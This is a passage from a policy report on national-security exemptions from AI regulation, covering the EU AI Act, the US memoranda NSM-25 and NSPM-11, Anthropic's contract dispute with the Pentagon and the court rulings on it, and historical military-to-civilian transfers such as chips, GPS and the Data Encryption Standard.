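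The AI Act expressly exempts private suppliers. Vogiatzoglou argues that the court's case law ranks as primary law and so overrides the act on this point. If the court agreed, the act could apply to the ministry's system in the first case, despite its military purpose, because a private company built it. The first of the five conditions, that civilian rules do not apply, would then not be met for much of contractors' work. Software that a ministry wrote entirely by itself would remain exempt.

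Constantino and van der Linden draw a more modest conclusion from the same judgment, which is easier to defend: the EU treaty did not oblige the legislators to exempt security work. The dispute over telecommunications data involved EU privacy rules that already bound the companies, and governments wanted to escape them. With the AI Act, the EU's own legislators chose not to regulate, so the court could decide that there is no EU rule for a government to evade. The European Commission does not treat the exemption as invalid. Its guidelines on the bans quote Privacy International, a judgment from the same day, for the principle that national security does not excuse states from EU law, but they then describe a private operator working for an intelligence agency as exempt.

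Vogiatzoglou's point about data protection law does not depend on a new ruling, because the court has already read that law's national security exception narrowly. If an internet provider or another private company first collected the personal data, EU data protection law still applies when a security agency's AI system processes them. A regulator may therefore have some control over military training data long before re-entry. It would not have the same control over whether the data were representative or over technical choices during training.

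Vogiatzoglou doubts that separate non-compliant versions would pay, partly because they would save little. The act's requirements for accuracy, robustness, transparency and security are fairly basic, and police systems already get relief from some of its duties. Her argument is plausible for a firm choosing between one product and two, although she gives no cost figures. It is less persuasive where the customer wants a separate version anyway, as the Pentagon does with its military-tuned models, because the developer or the customer has already paid for that version and using the exemption costs nothing extra.

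### Is an assessment at re-entry too late?

Emanuele Gambula of Lexify thinks critics overstate the gap. He told Besliu that the act applies as soon as anyone uses a military system for civilian purposes, "even briefly". He also argued that military standards already bind defence systems in practice before any civilian use.

Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi and Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX are more concerned with what an assessor can still find out at that stage. Ajanovic complained that evidence is lost about a model's data, its training and the assumptions its developers built into it. Slijper warned that systems trained under military conditions may fail EU standards when repurposed. He added that military systems change constantly, so a single assessment would soon be out of date.

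Gambula is right about when the law applies, but even if it applies immediately, a provider cannot supply records that nobody kept. The high-risk rules require documentation of the training data, so in principle a provider without it should fail the assessment. A late assessment would then keep the system out of civilian use, which is a better outcome than Ajanovic fears. However, providers assess most kinds of listed high-risk system themselves, so in the second case the police would be judging a tool that they were eager to use.

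His argument about military standards is harder to check because, as Schwab and colleagues noted, governments often don't publish them. Even a demanding standard would help a civilian assessor only if it covered data and training as well as performance, and if the assessor could read the results.

No EU institution follows defence technology after the EU has paid for it. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the European Defence Fund supports research and development and "does not go further than that". The Spanish company Indra leads EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project from the fund to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks, and also offers a product called IndraMind for both defence and civilian infrastructure. Hensoldt, which takes part in the FaRADAI project, said that neither its mission computers nor its military sensors had gone into civilian use. Besliu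 reports that neither company has explained what internal controls stop knowledge, data and tools from passing between its defence and civilian work, though this is not evidence that any have.

Gambula said that member states' sovereignty rules out American-style central oversight, but that national authorities could adopt common European frameworks. Ajanovic wants binding safeguards during military development. A requirement to keep records of exempt work for later inspection would be a smaller step. It would matter most for the error reports in the fourth case, because no system re-enters civilian use and nothing prompts a regulator to ask where the improvement came from.

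## What rules govern AI inside the exempted area?

Developers and users of exempt AI must still follow rules. In the United States, these come from presidential memoranda, Pentagon directives and individual contracts. In Britain, the judges who oversee state surveillance can inspect some of what the intelligence agencies do with AI. Some security rules are stricter than civilian law, particularly on secrecy and tampering. But the published American rules barely cover training data, and people outside the government can rarely enforce them.

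Under the second of the five conditions, such rules can replace civilian law only if they address the same risks and someone outside the project can enforce them.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a memorandum, NSM-25, that told agencies how to use AI in national security systems "while protecting human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, and safety" (White House, 2024). A companion framework prohibited certain uses, identified "high-impact" uses that needed more scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The EU AI Act similarly bans some uses and imposes extra duties on high-risk ones.

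The framework was not a statute, so a later president could withdraw it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance". The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

Under the first two, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and adapt commercial or open-source AI. They may customise AI or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. Assurance requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them. No company may be able to disable a system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Under accountability, agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders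 and agency heads are responsible for compliance.

Experts disagree about how much this changed. EPIC objects that NSPM-11 gives agencies little guidance on how to protect rights, and this criticism is sound, because the memorandum has no list of high-impact uses and no set of minimum practices. EPIC also criticises its reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have constitutional protections too. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found "more continuity than change" in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which pairs his assessment with one by Nguyen. He was comparing the memoranda's principles rather than their instructions to agencies, and both memoranda make humans in the chain of command responsible for AI. He also asked whether anyone would trust this White House to carry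 out a policy of responsible AI.

NSPM-11 also moves testing into the security agencies and makes it a condition of the contract. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, notes that the Biden administration sent the most advanced models to a civilian standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies took part voluntarily. Testers in the security agencies can use classified material, but they belong to the same part of government that wants to deploy the model quickly.

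### What the memorandum ordered

NSPM-11 left most of the detail to later documents. It gave officials until 3 September 2026 to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems, a classified annex and a revised directive on autonomous weapons. They had until 3 October to submit a risk-management strategy and standard testing methods for review.

The governance policy matters most for the second condition. Under NSPM-11, the policy's drafters must "maximize consistency" with the rules for other federal systems, such as memorandum M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". A policy that copied M-25-21's testing and assessment requirements would remove much of the difference between the rules for civilian and security agencies. But the drafters can omit whatever they consider inappropriate, and even a full copy would bind only agencies, as M-25-21 does.

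A deadline does not prove that a document exists, and agencies can issue rules without publishing them. The annex is secret, as was the one that accompanied NSM-25. The Pentagon did issue one internal rule. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's chief information officer signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August, and that it took effect on 8 September. The guidance covers how the department develops software with AI, so it is not a substitute for a policy on how agencies may use AI.

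Nobody can sue the government for breaking NSPM-11, because its final section states that it creates no enforceable rights. A person harmed by military AI would need to base a lawsuit on the Constitution or a statute.

### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last reissued in 2023, before NSPM-11 ordered the revision. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted its central rule in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth: designers must make sure the people in charge of these weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. Warren asked how the Pentagon decides what level is appropriate, and pointed out that no law prohibits it from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main restriction is therefore the Pentagon's own policy, which it can rewrite.

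Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned that the revision could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. Horowitz thought an update made sense given the pace of technical change, and that a clearer text would help the public understand a document written for officials. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for updating the existing definitions because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

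The Pentagon has reorganised the management of these programmes. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems. In the autumn he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new manager or command may improve supervision, but neither limits what the weapons may do.

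The directive would not cover the military analysts' tool in the opening example, because a program that reads intelligence reports is not a weapon. Most general-purpose AI that companies supply to the Pentagon is more like that tool than an autonomous drone.

### Limits written into a contract

A supplier can try to set limits in its contract where the law sets none. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, did this with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

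Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a separate version called Claude Gov. Anthropic allowed these customers to do more than ordinary ones, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had almost no means of enforcing these bans. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records risk scores, and Anthropic cannot see those scores or directly observe how the Pentagon uses the model. This lack of visibility could also weaken civilian law, because developers cannot report critical safety incidents to California if they don't know about them.

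In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that using it for surveillance might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic also believed that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance, in which case a contract allowing all lawful uses would allow too much.

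At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Anthropic had until 27 February to agree, or the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company over dangers such as spying or sabotage. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

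The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for wanting control. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that an army faces "operational uncertainty" when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A commander cannot easily plan around a company's policy, and the company is unelected. But the developer has tested the model and may know better than the customer where it fails. Nguyen argues that Congress should set the limits, rather than the Pentagon or the developer.

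Even if Anthropic was right, a restriction is a poor substitute for civilian law when the supplier cannot monitor it and the customer can refuse it. These two bans also covered only how the Pentagon used Claude, and did not require anyone to document training data or assess the model's other risks.

### Two designations and two courts

The courts reached opposite results partly because they were reviewing different designations. Hegseth made the two designations at about the same time under different procurement statutes, as Parloff explained in the legal publication Lawfare. Anthropic challenged one in a federal district court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

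On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the California case. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and breached the procurement statute. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to Claude once it was running in a national security system. The ruling set aside the first designation and the ban on contractors' commercial dealings with the company.

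On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny reported that the majority held the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk in its information systems. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who formed the majority, had stressed at the hearing in May that AI is unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Katsas's worry that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Lin had treated that risk as common to all such models, so it could not justify singling out one company.

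The two rulings are compatible. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors work on, but contractors may deal with Anthropic in their other business. Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's earlier, preliminary order was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's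 *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

Even if Anthropic ultimately wins its case, its limits would not bind the Pentagon. Lin accepted that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, so it can buy from a company that sets fewer limits. NSPM-11 also puts pressure on suppliers by directing agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. It allows waivers of up to a year where national security requires them. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a defence bill, before Congress in July, that would stop the government from designating a domestic company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. Such a law could restore some of the suppliers' bargaining power.

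### What Congress has not seen

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their technology on classified networks. Two months later Warren complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the terms, except that they allowed "lawful operational use". It had not explained its testing or its safeguards against mistakes and misuse, despite earlier requests from Congress. It had announced, as evidence of success, that more than 1.3 million employees had used its AI tools.

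In her letter, Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether their terms were identical. She also asked what safeguards they contained on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, whether the Pentagon had offered any company terms that it had refused Anthropic, and how it compares the accuracy of different companies' models. She requested answers by 20 July, in unclassified form as far as possible.

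Warren is a critic of the Pentagon's AI policy, and undisclosed safeguards may still be good. But Congress cannot check whether the Pentagon follows safeguards it cannot read. The supplier could in principle enforce the contract, but Anthropic's experience suggests a supplier may not know when the customer has broken it.

### British intelligence agencies

British agencies are at least as secretive. In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published on 3 November 2026, the campaign group Privacy International concludes that the agencies appear to use AI to sort through vast amounts of public and private data. The tools can probably analyse sentiment, map people's relationships, predict their movements and identify intelligence targets. The group also found that the government exempts the agencies from many rules even when it does regulate AI, leaving them with "few guardrails or consequences".

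The researchers had to piece this together from leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' public statements. These sources are good evidence of secrecy and reasonable evidence of the agencies' aims, but weaker evidence about guardrails, because they would rarely include an agency's internal rules. Privacy International also describes governments as reluctant to regulate AI at all, which makes the first condition harder to meet.

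In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets judicial commissioners, who are current or former senior judges, inspect and audit how the agencies use surveillance powers such as interception and the retention of bulk datasets. The commissioners can require officials to hand over documents and information, and can demand access to systems. A separate court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, hears complaints from the public and can award compensation.

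A commissioner could therefore ask how an AI tool selects messages from an intercepted collection, and whether that use was lawful and proportionate. This is stronger outside review than anything in NSPM-11. But commissioners supervise surveillance, and the act does not give them the job of assessing AI models. If a supplier improved its commercial model after working with an agency, their role would not require them to examine the improvement.

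### How security rules compare with civilian ones

The EU AI Act is a demanding yardstick for the American security rules, because many of its duties fall directly on developers.

| | Civilian AI under the EU AI Act | National security AI under NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluation of the most advanced models; assessment of high-risk systems from December 2027 | Testing of all AI that agencies adopt, using their own methods |
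| Records | Technical documentation that regulators can request | Left to the governance policy |
| Independent review | AI Office and national regulators, though providers assess most high-risk systems themselves | Agency heads and commanders, with some reports to White House officials |
| Redress | Complaints to a regulator, which can impose fines | No enforceable rights under the memorandum |
| Publicity | Summary of training content; public database for most high-risk systems | Classified annex; testing methods published "where appropriate" |

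Security agencies are stricter than the AI Act about whom to trust and how to protect information. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that a Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before the company could support classified projects. The government separately certified Claude's cloud security at the highest levels for unclassified data. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to protect those models from theft, but it has no equivalent of a security clearance.

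Operational testing can also go further than civilian testing. NSPM-11 defines a robust system as one that keeps performing in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions. It calls for a dedicated test range for national security AI, if Congress funds it. Testers who can simulate jamming, deception or a damaged network may find faults that an ordinary assessment would miss. However, these tests are meant to ensure that a system works for its military user, and they do not necessarily show whether it would, for example, treat loan applicants fairly.

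Independent review is harder to compare. A testing office inside the government could count as an outside enforcer if it were separate from the project and had the power to stop it. Nguyen describes independent evaluation as part of the system the security agencies are building, but wants Congress to fund it and write it into law. Until Congress does so, a president can withdraw the requirement as easily as Trump withdrew NSM-25.

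The clearest gap is in training data. NSPM-11 does not require a summary of training content, a copyright policy or a check that the data are representative. The classified annex could include such duties, but outsiders could not rely on them. If the American rules applied to the opening example, military testers would probably notice that the model loses track of information in long reports, because analysts need it to work. They would have less reason to ask whether the examples used to fix this problem came from a lawful source or represented anyone other than the people the ministry was watching.

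## How did chips and satellite navigation pass from military to civilian use?

Most of the microchip and satellite navigation technology that passed from military to civilian use was openly known. Private firms invented the microchip, and the US government bought almost all the early output. The Pentagon built GPS but planned a civilian signal from the start. Economists have found that defence research often stimulates private research, and that secrecy tends to slow the spread of inventions.

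### How the government created a market for chips

The chip industry grew out of the transistor, a small electronic switch and amplifier that AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, invented in 1947. AT&T wanted it for the telephone network. *Anteing Up*, a history of the industry (Slomovic 1988), found no sign that military demand had prompted the invention.

Bell's managers worried that the armed forces would classify the transistor and keep it off the civilian market. They told the military about it only about a week before announcing it publicly. Slomovic says they could do this because Bell had paid for the research itself. According to Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, one purpose of the private demonstration was to find out whether the military would insist on secrecy. The military did not insist, and it helped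 to publicise the technology. When Bell held a symposium on the transistor in September 1951, the military paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. By 1953 it was also funding trial production lines at five companies.

An integrated circuit combines many transistors on one piece of material. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first one in 1958 without government funding. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had a programme to shrink electronics, but none produced the integrated circuit.

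The government's main contribution was to buy the new chips when private companies would not. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, decided against using them in its new 360 computers. NASA chose them in 1962 for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and soon afterwards the Air Force did the same for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile.

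The economist John Tilton worked out how much of the market the government accounted for. Mowery uses Tilton's series, and Slomovic gives the yearly figures:

| Year | Government share of US chip sales | Sales to government ($ million) | Sales to everyone else ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 |
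| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 |

The split for the first three years is an estimate, and the government figures include NASA and other civilian agencies as well as the armed forces. Mowery also cites a second series that puts the government's share in 1965 at 55 percent. Both series start at 100 percent and fall steeply.

The share fell even though the government bought more chips every year, because civilian sales grew faster, from nothing to $197 million. The government paid high prices for the first chips, manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply, and the lower prices attracted civilian customers. Tilton found that each doubling of a firm's cumulative output cut its production costs by 20 to 30 percent. At 25 percent, three doublings would reduce the cost of a chip to about 42 percent of its original level (0.75³ ≈ 0.42).

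Some military chips went straight to the civilian market. More often, Slomovic writes, suppliers used their experience of military production to design different chips for commercial customers. The company in the opening example does much the same with its fix for the defence ministry.

### How the know-how spread

The Pentagon required chip suppliers to find a "second source", another American company that could make an identical product, so that a missile programme would not depend on a single factory. The supplier had to give a competitor its designs and explain enough of its production process for the copies to match. Military purchasing spread know-how through the industry this way, including to firms with commercial customers.

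Patent licensing spread chip technology further. In 1956 AT&T settled a US government antitrust case by signing a consent decree, a court-approved agreement that required it to license its patents widely. Mowery counts the decree among the policies that helped new companies enter the industry.

But Bell had already shared its transistor technology four years earlier (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021, *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*). At a nine-day conference in April 1952, it taught representatives of almost 40 companies how to make transistors. More than 30 companies then bought licences for $25,000 each, which counted towards future royalties.

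Nagler and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often later patents cited Bell's. They matched 72 patents from the group that developed the transistor with other companies' patents from the same year and technical field that had been cited equally often before 1952. After licensing began, the transistor patents gained extra citations equal to about 135 percent of the comparison group's average. The effect did not grow after the 1956 consent decree cut royalties to zero, which suggests that access to the technology mattered more than its price.

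The study lacks a well-matched comparison group because the transistor was such an unusual invention. Citations also cannot show whether licensing produced new inventions or only sped up ones that would have come anyway. The researchers could not fully separate the effect of the licences from that of the training, although most of the extra citations came from inventors who had not attended the training.

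### Did anything pass out of public view?

Some chip know-how spread privately. Companies exchanged production methods under the second-source rule without publishing them, and engineers took what they knew to new employers. Mowery reports that former employees of established electronics companies founded most of the new chip firms. A business that bought a commercial chip in 1966 could not have known which manufacturing steps a supplier had perfected for a missile.

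However, the military knew about the second-source exchanges and had demanded them. Companies exchanged the know-how out of public view, but this did not bypass a civilian check. Neither Mowery nor Slomovic describes any civilian approval process for chips that military work let companies avoid.

The US military was also unusually open about early computers. In 1945 officials at an Army laboratory proposed declassifying the logical design of ENIAC, the electronic computer the Army had funded to calculate artillery tables. A report on its successor, EDVAC, circulated so widely that Army lawyers ruled its basic ideas unpatentable. Mowery contrasts this openness with the attitude of the British and Soviet armed forces, and thinks the American military wanted a large civilian industry it could draw on.

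The Pentagon was more restrictive when it tried to regain the lead in chips. By the 1970s commercial chips often outperformed military ones, so around 1980 the Pentagon started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme. Contracts limited what companies could publish, export rules covered the technology, and the government could classify it. Slomovic reports that Intel and Advanced Micro Devices cited possible severe security restrictions as a reason for not taking part.

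The programme was meant to cost about $200 million over six years, but it took ten years and cost nearly $900 million. Slomovic reported in 1988 that it had met its first technical goals, and thought participants might reuse some of its techniques commercially. Mowery later judged that it had failed to meet its objectives. He attributed this to the government's small influence on a market that commercial customers by then dominated, so secrecy was probably not the only problem.

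### GPS and the limits on civilian use

According to a popular account, the loss of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 opened GPS to civilians. The Soviet Union shot down the airliner on 1 September 1983 after it strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The Reagan Library's *Global Positioning System for International Civil Use Post KAL007 Shootdown* lists a White House statement of 16 September about equipping civilian airliners with GPS. Nextgov's *How a 1983 Plane Crash Helped Speed Up Civilian Use of GPS* (2014) credits the Reagan administration with speeding up civilian use.

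Plans for civilian use predated the 1983 statement by ten years, as The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS* shows from programme documents. The Pentagon memorandum that set up the programme in April 1973 called for designers to consider civilian users' needs. A management plan from July 1974 provided for one signal "in the clear" for military and civilian users, alongside a more precise signal. A civilian receiver, the TI 4100, was already in use before the airliner was lost. The 1983 statement was therefore a public commitment to civilian use, which the Pentagon had already designed into the system.

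The Pentagon kept parts of GPS secret, including its estimated accuracy and some details of how it encrypted the military signal, but trade magazines were describing other parts of the system in 1973.

Under a policy called Selective Availability, the government also added errors to the civilian GPS signal so that an enemy could not use it to aim weapons precisely. President Bill Clinton ended this in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved from 300 metres to 20, according to Time. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, which made the change permanent, according to the official GPS website's page on *Selective Availability*. The government can still act against hostile use of GPS in a war zone, and says in its *Special Notices Regarding GPS Selective Availability* that it can do so without disrupting civilian users elsewhere.

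US export rules also restricted GPS receivers. They long treated a receiver as military equipment if it could navigate above 60,000 feet and at 1,000 knots or more, as a missile might need to. Many manufacturers therefore programmed civilian receivers to stop reporting their position beyond these limits.

The fifth condition is that no one checks a technology before it passes from military to civilian use. GPS had many checks, but they were meant to deny enemies an advantage. They did not test whether the system was safe for civilians, and adding errors to the signal made it less useful to pilots and ship captains. Still, the government had decided publicly what to release, and civilian users knew they were getting a restricted version.

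### Does defence research help private firms?

Chips and GPS are famous because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often defence research leads to civilian uses. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2023), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, looked at defence research more broadly, using data on industries in the rich countries of the OECD and on French firms.

Governments may fund industries that are already doing well, which would make public money look more productive than it is. To avoid this bias, Moretti and colleagues used only the changes in government research funding that they could predict from defence research budgets, which depend less on an industry's commercial prospects. They found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm.

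If a government spends $1 billion a year on research in an industry whose companies spend $2 billion of their own, an extra $100 million of public money would lead the companies to spend another $100 million to $120 million. The increase would be smaller in an industry whose companies spent less on research to begin with.

The study also found that productivity rose, and that private research in the same industry increased in other countries. SUERF's *The impact of public defence R&D spending on private R&D spending* cites other recent work that found large benefits to civilian industries in the United States.

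These results show that private research grows, but not that military knowledge has passed into civilian use. In a summary for the LSE, the researchers give several possible reasons for the growth. Knowledge may spread to other firms. Public money may also pay for an expensive laboratory that makes further projects worthwhile, or help a company that cannot borrow enough, and neither of these requires a military discovery to reach a civilian product. The estimates also do not separate secret research from open research.

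Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, studied what kind of defence work leads to commercial innovation. The US Air Force gives small companies research awards, traditionally through competitions on narrow topics, such as a durable conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran "open" competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

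Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the combined ranking decided who won. Howell and colleagues compared companies just above the cutoff with companies just below it, which should have been otherwise similar. They focused on 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not won such an award before, and followed them until early 2023.

Winning an open award raised a company's chance of later attracting venture capital by 12 percentage points; the sample average was about 7 percent. It also raised the chance of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points and of winning a larger kind of defence contract by 11.4 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although they made companies more likely to win another award of the same type. However, conventional competitions with less specific topics led to more patenting.

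This matters for the third condition, that exempt work must produce something of general use. Technology built to exact Air Force specifications seldom seems to have been useful elsewhere. Many companies that could choose what to develop adapted technology they were already developing for private customers, so it was generally useful before the military paid for anything.

The results apply most directly to companies near the cutoff. Venture capital and patents are also imperfect signs of civilian use. Howell and colleagues' main example of success, the start-up Anduril, won an open award in 2019 and makes military equipment. The study cannot test the effect of secrecy, because "open" refers to the choice of topic and none of these awards involves classified work. Howell and colleagues say that the vast majority of defence research is also unclassified. If so, defence research could have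 large average benefits even if very little comes out of secret projects.

### Does secrecy stop inventions from spreading?

The best test comes from the Second World War. From 1940 the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep an invention secret while it withheld their patents. Anyone who disobeyed risked up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders, on roughly one application in 25. They covered inventions ranging from radar to synthetic rubber. The office lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945.

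Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this mass release to estimate the effects of secrecy. Gross compared inventions that had been secret for different lengths of time, because officials had picked out the more important inventions and a simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would have been misleading. An invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for years, while one from 1945 was released within months. Gross measured both against other patents from the same year and technical field.

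For firms without wartime research contracts, longer secrecy meant less follow-on invention. Secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference was clearest in patents that other inventors filed three or four years later, and then faded. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was lost, but the original ideas were not permanently forgotten.

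Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 technical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime chemical patents. The 1944 and 1946 editions contained almost none of the terms from secret patents, but about a tenth of those from ordinary patents. By 1949 the difference was no longer significant. The use of terms from secret patents in books also rose sharply after 1945, which suggests the secrecy orders had worked as intended.

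The evidence is incomplete. The Patent Office started printing citations only in 1947, so Gross could not count earlier ones. Gross also left out patents from the atomic bomb project, which stayed secret for longer. A citation shows that two inventions are closely related, but not that one inventor learned from the other.

Some of the results suggest that secrecy mainly held back outsiders. Gross found no detectable fall in citations to inventions by firms that held wartime research contracts. These contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, though the study does not prove that this explains the difference. Secrecy also had no detectable effect on how often companies built on their own patents.

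### Why AI may be different

On the third condition, the chip industry is a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears. In 1962 the government was the only customer for integrated circuits, and its orders paid for the industry to learn how to make them. The companies that now supply AI to the Pentagon had large commercial businesses before it hired them. They are more like Intel at the time of the Very High Speed programme, when civilian customers were driving progress and the military was trying to catch up. Military work is less likely to be what makes their models generally useful, although it may still reveal a fault or lead to a better training method.

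However, the fourth condition is easier to meet, because anything useful that does come out of the work can spread with much less effort. A chip maker that wanted to use Bell's invention needed a licence, training and a factory, while copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. Secrecy can still work, for instance if the military version stays on an isolated network, but only if no copy gets out.

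The company may be able to reuse a fix to the ministry's model in its commercial products without copying the weights. In the opening example, the engineers who make the fix work for the same company that sells to banks and hospitals, so they are insiders, like Gross's wartime contractors. A secrecy rule could stop them from publishing the fix but not from reusing it, unless the contract or the classification rules also forbade reuse. A company with a large commercial business has good reason to resist such a ban, as the chip makers' reluctance to join the Very High Speed programme suggests.

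Selling an AI model also does not reveal how the developer improved it. Du Pont, by contrast, could hardly offer a new chemical in its catalogue without disclosing that the chemical existed. A hospital using the improved model would see fewer mistakes in long documents but could not know that the improvement came from work on intelligence reports.

The US government kept some control over GPS after its release because it ran the satellites and could degrade the signal. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can similarly restrict or withdraw it later, but it has no such control over copies of the weights that others hold.

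## What happened when secret work on codes and hacking tools reached the market?

Secret work on codes and hacking tools has helped civilian users in some cases and harmed them in others. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard with private advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and apart from its short key, the standard proved stronger than critics feared. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography but kept it secret until academics had discovered it independently. The NSA probably planted a back door in a random-number standard that commercial products then used. American limits on exported encryption left websites open to attack long after the government had lifted those limits. In 2017, attackers used a stolen NSA tool that helped cause billions of dollars of damage.

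### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that, without protection, a thief who copied the message authorising a withdrawal could resend it until the machine was empty. IBM also submitted its cipher to the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), which wanted one method for protecting the government's unclassified data. In 1977 the Bureau adopted the cipher as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

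The Bureau published the whole cipher, but IBM would not fully explain the S-boxes, the lookup tables that do much of the scrambling. IBM said NSA testing had produced sensitive information, which the agency had asked it not to discuss. Critics suspected the NSA had used the tables to hide a "trapdoor" for itself.

They also thought the key was too short. The NSA and IBM had compromised on 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion (2⁵⁶) keys. A fast enough machine could try them all. At a workshop in 1976, most participants estimated that such a machine would cost $10 million to $12 million and take two to ten years to build. It would then need six months to ten years to try every key. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

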